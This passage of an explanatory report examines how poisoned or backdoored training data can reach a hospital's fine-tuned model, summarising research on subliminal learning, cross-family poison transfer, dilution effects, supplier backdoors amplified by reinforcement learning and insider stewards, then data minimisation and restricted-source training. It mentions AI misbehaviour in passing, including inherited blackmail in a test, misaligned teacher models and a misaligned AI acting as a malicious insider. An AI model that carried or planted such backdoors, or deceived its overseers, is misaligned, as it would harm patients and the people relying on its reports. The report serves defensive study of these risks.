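These figures assume that the developer draws documents one at a time. If the developer instead keeps a random tenth of all websites, and all 5,000 poisoned documents are on one site, there is a 90% chance of keeping none of them and a 10% chance of keeping them all. The average number kept is still 500.

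### Choosing by source or by quality

Selecting documents by source or quality can keep out much more poisoned data than a random draw, or much less. In each case below, the developer keeps 10 million of the 1 billion documents.

| Selection rule | Where or what the poison is | Poisoned documents kept | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anywhere | About 50 | 0.0005% |
| Approved sources | Only on sites that the developer rejects | 0 | 0% |
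| Approved sources | Only on sites that the developer approves | 5,000 | 0.05% |
| Quality score | Obvious gibberish | Close to 0 | Close to 0% |
| Quality score | Passes as often as ordinary text | About 50 | 0.0005% |
| Quality score | Written to pass the filter | Up to 5,000 | Up to 0.05% |

In the worst cases, the developer keeps every poisoned document and makes the poisoned share of the data a hundred times larger. How well source approval works therefore depends on whether outsiders can write to the approved sources. An outside attacker has far fewer ways to insert poisoned documents if the list contains only a publisher's own articles than if it includes Wikipedia or open discussion forums.

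Quality scores are weaker evidence of safety because they don't measure it. In Graf and colleagues' test, 47.1% of the poisoned pages that reached the quality filter passed it. Of the pages with poisoned comments, 5.5% survived all the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The filters score a page as a whole, so a poisoned comment can enter the dataset along with a good article.

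An attacker can make poisoned text more likely to get through by testing it against publicly available filters before posting it. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data, so they did not measure how many would have survived a filter.

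The hospital selects data by source when it takes notes only from its own archive. This keeps poisoned web data out of fine-tuning, but it doesn't keep out poison that looks harmless or comes from a trusted party.

### Poison in the supplier's model

Because the hospital starts from a supplier's model, it would also inherit any backdoor from the supplier's pretraining data.

Fine-tuning on clean notes might weaken the backdoor, but results vary on how much. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over another. In their largest, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the poison raised the preference for the chosen company by 19 percentage points, and that increase fell to 2.6 points after clean instruction training. Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor hardly changed, with a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Their poisoned models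 also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

NSA, CISA and partner agencies advise organisations to ask suppliers which data they used and require them to certify that it contained no known compromised data. This certification could cover an expired domain that someone had reported, but not a poisoned comment that nobody had noticed.

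## Which poisoned data can pass review?

Poisoned data can pass review when each item is harmless on its own and the damage comes from a pattern across many items. Reviewers usually judge items one at a time, so they can miss the combined effect of training on all of them. They also can't detect a backdoor in a supplier's model by reviewing the data.

Suppose doctors describe a recovering patient as "stable" in half of their notes and "comfortable" in the other half, while a model writing artificial notes under a hidden instruction uses "stable" 52% of the time. No reviewer would object to either word. In 10,000 artificial notes, "stable" would appear about 5,200 times instead of 5,000, a gap that would almost never occur by chance. A model trained on the notes can learn this difference, but to detect it, a reviewer would have to know which word to count and how often doctors normally use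 it.

### True notes, misleading selection

An insider can poison a dataset without writing anything false. Suppose two drugs work equally well for a condition and doctors prescribe each half the time. A steward picks 300 notes that contain a certain ward code, all from patients who received the first drug. Every note is genuine, every prescription is correct, and every fingerprint matches the archive. The model may still learn to recommend the first drug whenever that code appears.

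A table of drugs by ward code would expose the pattern, because an honest selection would contain about 150 notes for each drug. But the reviewer would have to think to make that table. A vocabulary of 10,000 terms has about 50 million possible pairs, so testing them all would flag about 50 harmless pairs even if the test gave only one false alarm in a million. The hospital's random draw protects better here, provided no steward can override it.

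Correct labels can also make poisoned data less effective. Clarke and colleagues discuss earlier attacks on image classifiers in which poisoned pictures contained a trigger but kept their correct labels. The classifier could learn the label from a picture's ordinary features and ignore the trigger, so the attackers had to make those features less useful.

### Notes written by a compromised model

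The hospital might use synthetic notes to avoid exposing real patients. Reviewers could check them for errors and names, but the model that wrote them may pass on traits that appear nowhere in the text. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*.

Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, describe the experiment:

1. The researchers told a *teacher* model that it loved owls.
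2. The teacher generated training data unrelated to animals, such as sequences of numbers.
3. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait.
4. They fine-tuned a *student*, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on what remained.

Students trained on the numbers chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. The researchers also used *misaligned* teachers, meaning teachers with a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour. Students of these teachers picked up the tendency even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

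Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher model could pass on a preference through ordinary sentences. The teacher reworded 1,000 sentences many times, and an AI judge discarded versions that changed the meaning. Student models chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often when their teacher favored dolphins than when it was neutral. The effect was 18.1 points even when every sentence insulted dolphins. It varied greatly between animals, with 11.1 points for eagles, less than 3 for elephants and wolves, and no clear effect for owls.

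Word blocklists do not reliably stop the transfer either. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a test that hid the words on a standard blocklist from the student during training. Five toxic words on the list still became at least 1,000 times more likely in the student's output, because related words outside the list carried the signal.

### Does the student have to share the teacher's starting point?

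In the original experiments, traits transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. One explanation is that two copies of a model store their traits in the same parameters, so a change that makes the student imitate the teacher's numbers can also move it towards the teacher's traits.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested this condition by training a teacher to count letters and having it answer unrelated requests. A student with the same base, trained on those answers, improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. That model could learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

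Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor from a teacher model to its students. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. The students trained only on number sequences, using the teacher's probabilities for each next token. On average, they then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none of the others. When the students trained on the generated numbers alone, the researchers needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0%. A hospital that receives only finished text is therefore probably at lower risk than the main result suggests.

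The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when these instructions matched those in training but in only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found the effect only with small adapters and a common family of training algorithms. Clarke and colleagues did see the effect when they fine-tuned all the parameters, but it usually faded as training continued.

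These limits are less reassuring for the hospital than for a large AI company. The hospital would probably work in the conditions where transfer is most likely: training a small adapter, giving it the same instructions in training and in use, and generating synthetic notes with the supplier's model that the hospital already has.

### Poison that crosses model families

Data can still be unsafe when the teacher and student come from different model families. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to favour one of four subjects, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while answering everyday requests. They then removed answers that seemed to refer to the subject. Students from several other families still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers.

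The researchers tried 11 defences that inspect or alter the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the teacher's subject as its favourite after each of four treatments of the data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a random 10%, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
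| Filter with an AI judge that knows the attack and its target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Have another model reword every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Filter with a classifier trained on real examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that the informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers and raised false alarms on clean data at similar rates. Rewording helped in three of four cases. The researchers write that they cannot point to the poison in the text even when they know the target.

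The same kinds of checks are still worth running, because they caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset that used an unusual trigger word. The main Phantom Transfer datasets also consisted entirely of poisoned answers, which is a much stronger attack than a few bad notes among 200,000. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human reviewers.

There is also evidence that some unwanted traits do not transfer. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) studied a Chinese model that was 45 points more censored on questions sensitive in China than on matched controls. American models trained on its answers improved at financial reasoning but did not become more censored. The Phantom Transfer teachers were instructed to express their bias in every answer and this model was not, which may explain the different results.

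A model can also inherit traits from its teacher without an attacker being involved. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits of Google's Gemini that included blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these traits, but deleting the prompts did not. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed in a deliberate stress test that AI-written training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

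The hospital should therefore record which model wrote each synthetic note, and test that model as well as its notes. Gisler and colleagues suggest both measures but did not test them.

### When clean data completes the poison

Testing a batch of data by training on it can miss poisoned data, just as reading it can, though training seems safer. In dilution experiments by Clarke and colleagues, number lists from a German-speaking teacher seemed harmless until the researchers added clean lists.

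Extra training time did not explain the result, since a model trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still never answered in German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. The researchers then kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. When 30% of the lists were poisoned, the model answered 58.7% of prompts with the trigger in German. It answered none of them in German when the lists were all clean or all poisoned.

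Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for the fraction L of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

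The experiments mostly fit this pattern. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, as did removing the trigger names in all nine versions the researchers tried. However, the formula does not explain why one model learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Developers sometimes take training examples that contain cheating and add an instruction that openly asks for it, hoping the model will not cheat without the instruction. When Clarke and colleagues trained only on such examples, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When these examples made up 20% of the training data and ordinary ones made up the rest, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so an ordinary test would have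 missed the change.

Two batches that each pass a trial can therefore be unsafe together. If the hospital adds clean notes to an approved version, it should test the combined set again, even if it trusts the person who added them.

How far the result extends to larger systems is unclear. The researchers used a small image classifier and two language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on data they had constructed. Nearly all the experiments used adapters, and none involved pretraining. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as templates or tags, before mixing data. For the hospital, this could mean giving every ward's notes the same header, but nobody has yet tested the idea as a defence.

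### A steward with bad intentions

Someone on the access list can approve poisoned data without having to evade the controls. The manifest then lists the poisoned files as correct, and the log records an authorised change. In its research on poisoned fine-tuning data, Anthropic says the attacker could be a malicious insider or a misaligned AI. An AI agent that cleans or writes notes should therefore count as an identity on the access list.

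A small subset helps the reviewer because it is possible to read more of it. If reviewers read a share f of the notes and recognise a poisoned one with probability r, their chance of catching at least one of m poisoned notes is about:

1 − (1 − f × r)ᵐ

Suppose they read 1,000 notes and a steward has planted 100.

| | Subset of 200,000 | Subset of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of notes that reviewers read | 0.5% | 10% |
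| Chance of catching one if all poisoned notes are recognisable | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| Chance if reviewers recognise one in twenty | 2% | 39% |
| Chance if every poisoned note looks normal | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned share of the training data | 0.05% | 1% |

The last row shows how a small subset also helps the insider, whose poisoned examples make up a larger share of it. Whether that larger share matters depends on the attack. For the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so a smaller subset would give the insider little extra help. The success of Phantom Transfer depended on the share instead, and 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

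A comment on the researchers' post suggests a reason for the difference. Clean data rarely contains an unusual trigger, so it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the hidden behaviour, but every clean example competes with a preference meant to appear everywhere. If this is right, cutting the subset is riskiest when the insider wants to shift the model's behaviour in general.

The hospital's main protection is its two-person rule, but the second steward can still miss well-disguised poison. The closest evidence comes from software, where *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of April 2026* describes a test with 11 sabotaged research codebases. The best AI auditor scored 0.77 at telling sabotaged from unsabotaged code, where guessing would score 0.5, and people with AI assistance did slightly worse. Reviewers of medical notes might do better or worse.

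The second steward would have a better chance of detecting poisoned notes if the request for approval included, along with the text of the new notes, who or what wrote them, which rule selected them, and how their wards, drugs and common phrases compare with those in a random sample from the archive. Two-person approval still fails if the stewards collude or if an attacker controls both accounts.

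Developers with read-only access cannot edit a note, but they could still influence the model by training on a misleading selection of approved notes or repeating some of them many times. The training program should therefore use the whole approved version and record how often it uses each file.

### Clean notes, compromised base model

If the supplier's model already has a backdoor, the backdoor may survive fine-tuning even if the hospital reviews its notes perfectly. Fine-tuning corrects the errors a model makes on the training notes. If the trigger never appears in those notes, the backdoor causes no errors there, so fine-tuning does not directly correct it. The strongest backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments survived training on clean data almost unchanged.

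Later training can strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used poisoned examples to teach models to consult an outside service controlled by an attacker. After this fine-tuning, the models consulted the service in at most 0.2% of cases. Clean reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 40–98% on the kinds of task used in training and 13–30% on new ones, because the service gave correct answers and the models earned more reward by using it. AI auditors were little help, since only 4.5% of the cases they flagged were genuine.

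The hospital would be less exposed if it trained the model only to imitate real letters and gave it no access to outside services, but it would still need to trust the supplier's model. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) treat poisoned model files as a supply-chain risk alongside poisoned datasets, and warn that either can let an attacker run code on a user's computer. A matching fingerprint in the manifest does not show that the model file is safe.

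Switching off an unknown backdoor is difficult. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to do so in 16 models by pushing the models' internal calculations in a chosen direction. A general-purpose direction worked no better than random ones. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a hospital would not know the trigger.

### Tracing behaviour back to the data

If the finished model behaves strangely, the hospital can look for the notes responsible. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda say in *GhostBusters* that an AI judge can do this well when the behaviour is obvious in the documents. Subtle signals spread across a dataset are much harder to trace. The paper's method, GradDiff, identified the hidden trait in the Phantom Transfer data without being told what to look for, but the researchers had clean versions of those datasets, which a hospital would rarely have.

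Another approach tests the dataset as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for an instruction that would have made a model likely to write the whole set. A single answer may be only slightly more likely under the instruction "favour owls" than under no instruction, but these small differences add up over thousands of answers. In theory, a perfect search would recover the teacher's original instruction. The method suits synthetic notes better than notes by hundreds of doctors, who had no common instruction.

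Even a successful trace may not show which notes to delete. Engels and Nanda could remove some traits by changing the teacher model, but they do not know which examples carried those traits. If a source looks suspicious, the hospital may have to replace every note from that source.

### Training on separate parts

The hospital could also divide the notes into k separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote on a question such as which dose to put in a letter. Each poisoned note can influence only the model trained on its part. If m notes are poisoned, at least k − m models are clean, and they are a majority when m is less than k/2.

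Protection against 100 poisoned notes would therefore require at least 201 models, each trained on fewer than 1,000 notes. Models trained on so little data might write poor letters. The guarantee also assumes that the clean models agree on the right answer, and all the models would share any backdoor in the supplier's model.

Dividing the data by source takes fewer models and can reveal which ward's or vendor's data makes a model behave differently. The dilution study suggests that this method can also miss poisoning, because a model trained only on the poisoned lists and one trained only on the clean lists would both have answered in English. A better test is to train one model on all the data and then one more for each source, with that source left out. With ten sources, that takes 11 training runs, which may be practical for small adapters. The test still works only if the prompts contain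 the trigger or something close to it.

### Testing the finished model

Tests of the finished model can detect poison from any source, including the supplier. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and an AI judge looked for odd answers. The judge flagged every evaluation of the models with an open preference, but also 30% of evaluations of the clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only in response to a trigger. A more elaborate automated audit barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

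Rare triggers are hard to find by chance. If one ordinary prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Testers can improve their odds by using prompts that resemble the training data. In the cheating experiment, Clarke and colleagues tried an instruction that was similar to the trigger but did not mention cheating. The model gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model, so testers can find part of the behaviour without the exact trigger.

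For the hospital, this means testing letters with each ward's real headers, abbreviations and templates, changing one at a time. Testing should continue after the model enters service. If doctors keep making the same correction to letters that share an unusual phrase, the hospital has a specific pattern to investigate.

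## What does a model lose when it is trained on less data?

What a model loses depends more on which data the developer removes than on how much. Removing repeated or garbled text can improve a model, and removing some examples from a large set of similar ones often does little harm. Removing rare cases, or the main source on a subject, can leave a gap that the remaining data does not fill.

### Removing repeats and noise

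Repeated text takes up training time and teaches the model little new. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on the company's reasoning model of the same name, says that thoroughly removing duplicates consistently improved models during pretraining and on later reasoning tests, though it gives no figure for the gain. The developers removed exact copies, near-copies and pages built from the same template. They also thinned out documents by different people that said almost the same thing, such as solutions to a common programming exercise.

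Repetitive data can mislead developers who test a data mixture on small models. In an earlier experiment, Microsoft AI trained two models on about 20 trillion tokens each, from the same sources in different proportions. One mixture contained more science and the other more code. On a science test, the science-heavy mixture did better in small models and early in the training of large ones, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it about midway through that training. Two high-quality but repetitive sources supplied 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. Microsoft AI suspects that these sources helped small models but had too little variety for large ones. A hospital that tests its selection rule on a small model could therefore pick the wrong notes for a larger one.

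### How few entries are enough?

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, turned the legal principle into a mathematical problem. They treat a dataset as a table with a row for each person and a column for each kind of fact. The developer may blank out any entry, and the aim is to keep as few entries as possible while

J(θ_reduced) − J(θ_full) ≤ α

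Here J is a model's average error on the complete original data, θ_full is the model trained on everything, θ_reduced is the model trained on the remaining entries, and α is the largest loss of quality the developer will accept. The choice is made entry by entry because a fact that is redundant for one person may matter for another. Medical history, for example, might affect some loan applications but not others.

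The researchers tested this on a bank's marketing records for 11,162 customers, using a quarter of them for training. The most effective method started with random selections of the training data, trained a model on each, kept the best selections, and combined and altered them over many rounds. It could cut the training data to 18.75% of its original size with a 2% drop in accuracy, or to 6.25% with a 5% drop. The models were simple and sorted customers into two classes, so the percentages are of little use for estimating how many notes a model needs to write a good discharge letter.

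The search requires the full dataset and many training runs, and it doesn't identify a single right subset. When Ganesh and colleagues ran the method five times, keeping a quarter of the entries each time, no two of the resulting subsets overlapped by more than 25.51%. Two random selections of that size would share about a quarter of their entries, so this overlap may be little better than chance. A hospital could use such an experiment to show that 200,000 notes are enough, but not that those particular 200,000 are necessary.

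Privacy improved less than the reduction in size would suggest. The researchers simulated a thief who has a person's full record and looks for the matching row in the reduced data. With pictures of handwritten digits, the thief's score stayed close to 1, an almost certain match, for most methods even when only about 20% of the data remained. A thief could also infer many of the missing values from statistical patterns. Deleting whole records at random lowered the risk of a match in step with the size of the dataset, because a thief can't match a deleted record, but deleting the least useful columns barely lowered it. Stripping fields from the hospital's 200,000 approved notes may therefore not stop a thief from identifying the patients.

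Choosing entries with privacy in mind helped in some cases. When Ganesh and colleagues prioritised removing features with many distinct values, the risk of a match in the digits data fell by more than half at the same accuracy, but they saw no similar benefit in a set of employment records. Membership inference against the trained models also became less successful as the data shrank, though the size of the drop varied.

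*SoK*, a review of this research (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), adds two questions to the framework: when an organisation removes the data, and which attacker it wants to stop. Both matter here because reducing the data after collection does not stop an insider who can read the full dataset during the search.

### Models trained on restricted sources

Three recent projects trained much larger models under strict rules about sources.

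In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used only text that is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They rejected some collections because they could not trust the licence labels. They collected 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources, which filtering and deduplication cut to 1.8 terabytes. They trained models called Comma on this smaller version.

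*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss family of models trained on text in 1,811 languages. The developers checked which websites were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed those sites' pages from all earlier crawls too, which reduced the English tokens by about 8% and tokens in other languages by 4%. They also limited code to permissive licences, masked email addresses and bank account numbers, and filtered out toxic text.

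Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 only on "clean, enterprise-grade data". In pretraining, this meant public and licensed text written by humans, with no text that the developers had generated with language models and no ready-made open training datasets. The company's crawler obeyed websites' opt-outs, and the developers excluded sites on a US government list of piracy markets. Outsiders cannot fully check the claim because Microsoft does not publish a complete list of its datasets and suppliers.

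The table compares the results. Each row uses different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Training data | Compared with | Result | Does it isolate the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, 1.7 billion parameters | 28 billion tokens | The same model trained on FineWeb, a filtered web collection | 40.8 against 43.7 | Yes |
| Comma, 7 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Llama 1, 7 billion | 54.7 against 53.4 | No, only size and token count match |
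| Comma, 7 billion | 2 trillion tokens | Llama 2, 7 billion | 57.4 against 55.8 | No, for the same reason |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Language: 67.5 against 67.3. Facts: 58.9 against 66.7 | No |
| MAI-Thinking-1, 1 trillion (35 billion active per token) | 30 trillion tokens, then 3.55 trillion more | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and others | "Competitive" with Sonnet 4.6 on many tests | No |

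The small Comma experiment is the most informative, because the researchers trained identical models and changed only the dataset. The model trained on open-licence data scored higher than the one trained on the Pile, an older collection with a similar variety of sources (40.8 against 39.6), but lower than the one trained on FineWeb. The gap with FineWeb was concentrated in a few areas. The open-licence model did slightly better on a test of academic knowledge (29.5 against 29.1) and much worse on one about everyday situations (39.9 against 48.2). Kandpal and colleagues note that their collection has little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports. Selecting data by licence therefore changed which subjects the model knew, although nobody had selected by subject.

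Every model in that experiment saw the same number of tokens, so the experiment does not show what happens when permitted data runs out. The larger Comma models give some indication. Their developers repeated many sources six times to reach 1 trillion tokens, and repeated some up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion. They think this repetition probably held back the 2-trillion-token model. Repetition also makes memorisation more likely, so a strict source rule can increase the risk of exposing the text it permits.

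The other comparisons don't isolate the effect of using less data, because the models differ in too many other ways. Apertus has its own architecture and a training method designed to suppress verbatim copying, and about 40% of its data is not in English. Any of these could have contributed to its lower score on facts. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition and 52.8% on a demanding programming test, which shows that a developer can build a strong model under Microsoft's rules. But Microsoft reports no matching model trained without those rules, so we can't tell how they affected performance. None of these projects resembles a hospital cutting its archive to 2%. Microsoft's rules, for example, still left 29.2 trillion different tokens to choose from.

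### When a whole source disappears

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how website opt-outs affect model performance. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each from the same web collection, one including the sites that had opted out and one excluding them. Those sites held 8% of the tokens. The average score on ten general tests was 42.5 with the sites and 42.8 without them, which is no meaningful difference. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which held another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6.

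Websites republish each other's articles, which helps preserve a model's abilities after filtering but also lets excluded content back in, much as copied text does in hospital notes. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a *New York Times* article, and after filtering 0.267% still did. The filtered model reproduced less of the newspaper's text, but it also lost some knowledge, answering 27.5% of questions about the newspaper's articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the unfiltered model.

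Medicine was the clearest exception. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, either with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on public health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. These gains are small, and some unrelated scores moved by about a point between runs. In the same test on a model trained on only 100 billion tokens in total, the first score fell slightly and the second rose by only 0.6 points. A short trial can therefore miss the effect of losing a specialist source.

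The hospital's rule leaves out psychiatric notes, so its model may write worse letters for surgical patients who also have a psychiatric condition. O'Brien and colleagues used the same effect deliberately when they filtered out biology they did not want a model to learn. The hospital should test letters for surgical patients with psychiatric conditions separately before deciding it can do without the notes.

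### A condition in one note out of 2,000

A random draw reduces the number of notes about a rare condition but not their share, as with poisoned notes. Suppose one note in 2,000 mentions such a condition, and the hospital sets aside a tenth for testing.

| | Candidate pool | Random subset |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Notes that mention the condition | 5,000 | About 100 |
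| Share of all notes | 0.05% | About 0.05% |
| Of these, available for training | 4,500 | About 90 |
| Of these, available for testing | 500 | About 10 |

Ninety clinical notes that mention a condition may be enough for a model to learn its name and usual drug, but not how treatment differs for pregnant patients or those with kidney failure. The notes may also be less varied than their number suggests. If a hospital protects privacy by including either all of a patient's notes or none, and each affected patient has 20 notes that mention the condition, those notes come from only about five people.

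If the model got every letter about this condition wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. It could fail completely on 40 such conditions and still satisfy a hospital that accepted a loss of 2 percentage points. Testing the condition separately is better, but ten notes give only a very rough estimate. If the model handles eight of them correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

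A random draw may leave the model knowing too little about a small group, but selecting the most useful records may put too many of that group's records at risk. Ganesh and colleagues warn that minimisation tends to remove records that resemble the majority, because they are redundant, and so leaves minorities more exposed to privacy attacks. They did not test this, but it fits the earlier coreset experiment, in which the selection method favoured unusual pictures that were easy to detect.

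Filters for quality or offensive language can also remove far more text from some groups than from others. C4, a widely used collection of web text, excluded every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) estimated each page's dialect with an automatic classifier and found that the filter had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures depend on the classifier's labels, and they measure how much text was lost, not the effect on a model's performance. A hospital filter that rejects badly spelled notes might remove most of the notes from one ward or from doctors writing in a second language. Reviewers can check for this by comparing rejection rates between groups before they approve the subset.

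One remedy is to relax the rule for small groups. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied quality and toxicity filters only to the 20 languages with the most text, because the other languages had so little. This kept scarce text but also let through more low-quality or offensive material.

The hospital could instead include extra notes about the rare condition, say 1,000 of the 5,000 rather than 100. These notes would then make up 0.5% of the subset, ten times their normal share, and the model might mention the condition too often. The hospital could correct for this by giving each of them a tenth of the usual weight in the training average, and the model would still train on ten times as many different cases. However, these patients' data would be more exposed, since each of their notes would have a 20% chance of entering the training data instead of 2%.

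### When the rule is too tight

A rule that leaves developers without the data they need could also weaken security. They might save notes from an earlier project, ask a colleague with wider access to export some, or keep a private copy in case their permission expires. These copies would not be controlled by the access list or recorded in the manifest.

This risk is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Microsoft leak is not an example, because the researchers created their sharing link to publish models, not to get around a restriction. The hospital could gather its own evidence by recording how many requests for more data it refuses, how long approving the rest takes, and how many unapproved copies it finds before and after it tightens the rule. A quick, documented way to request another 1,000 notes would give developers less reason to make unapproved copies and would show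 reviewers where the subset is too small.
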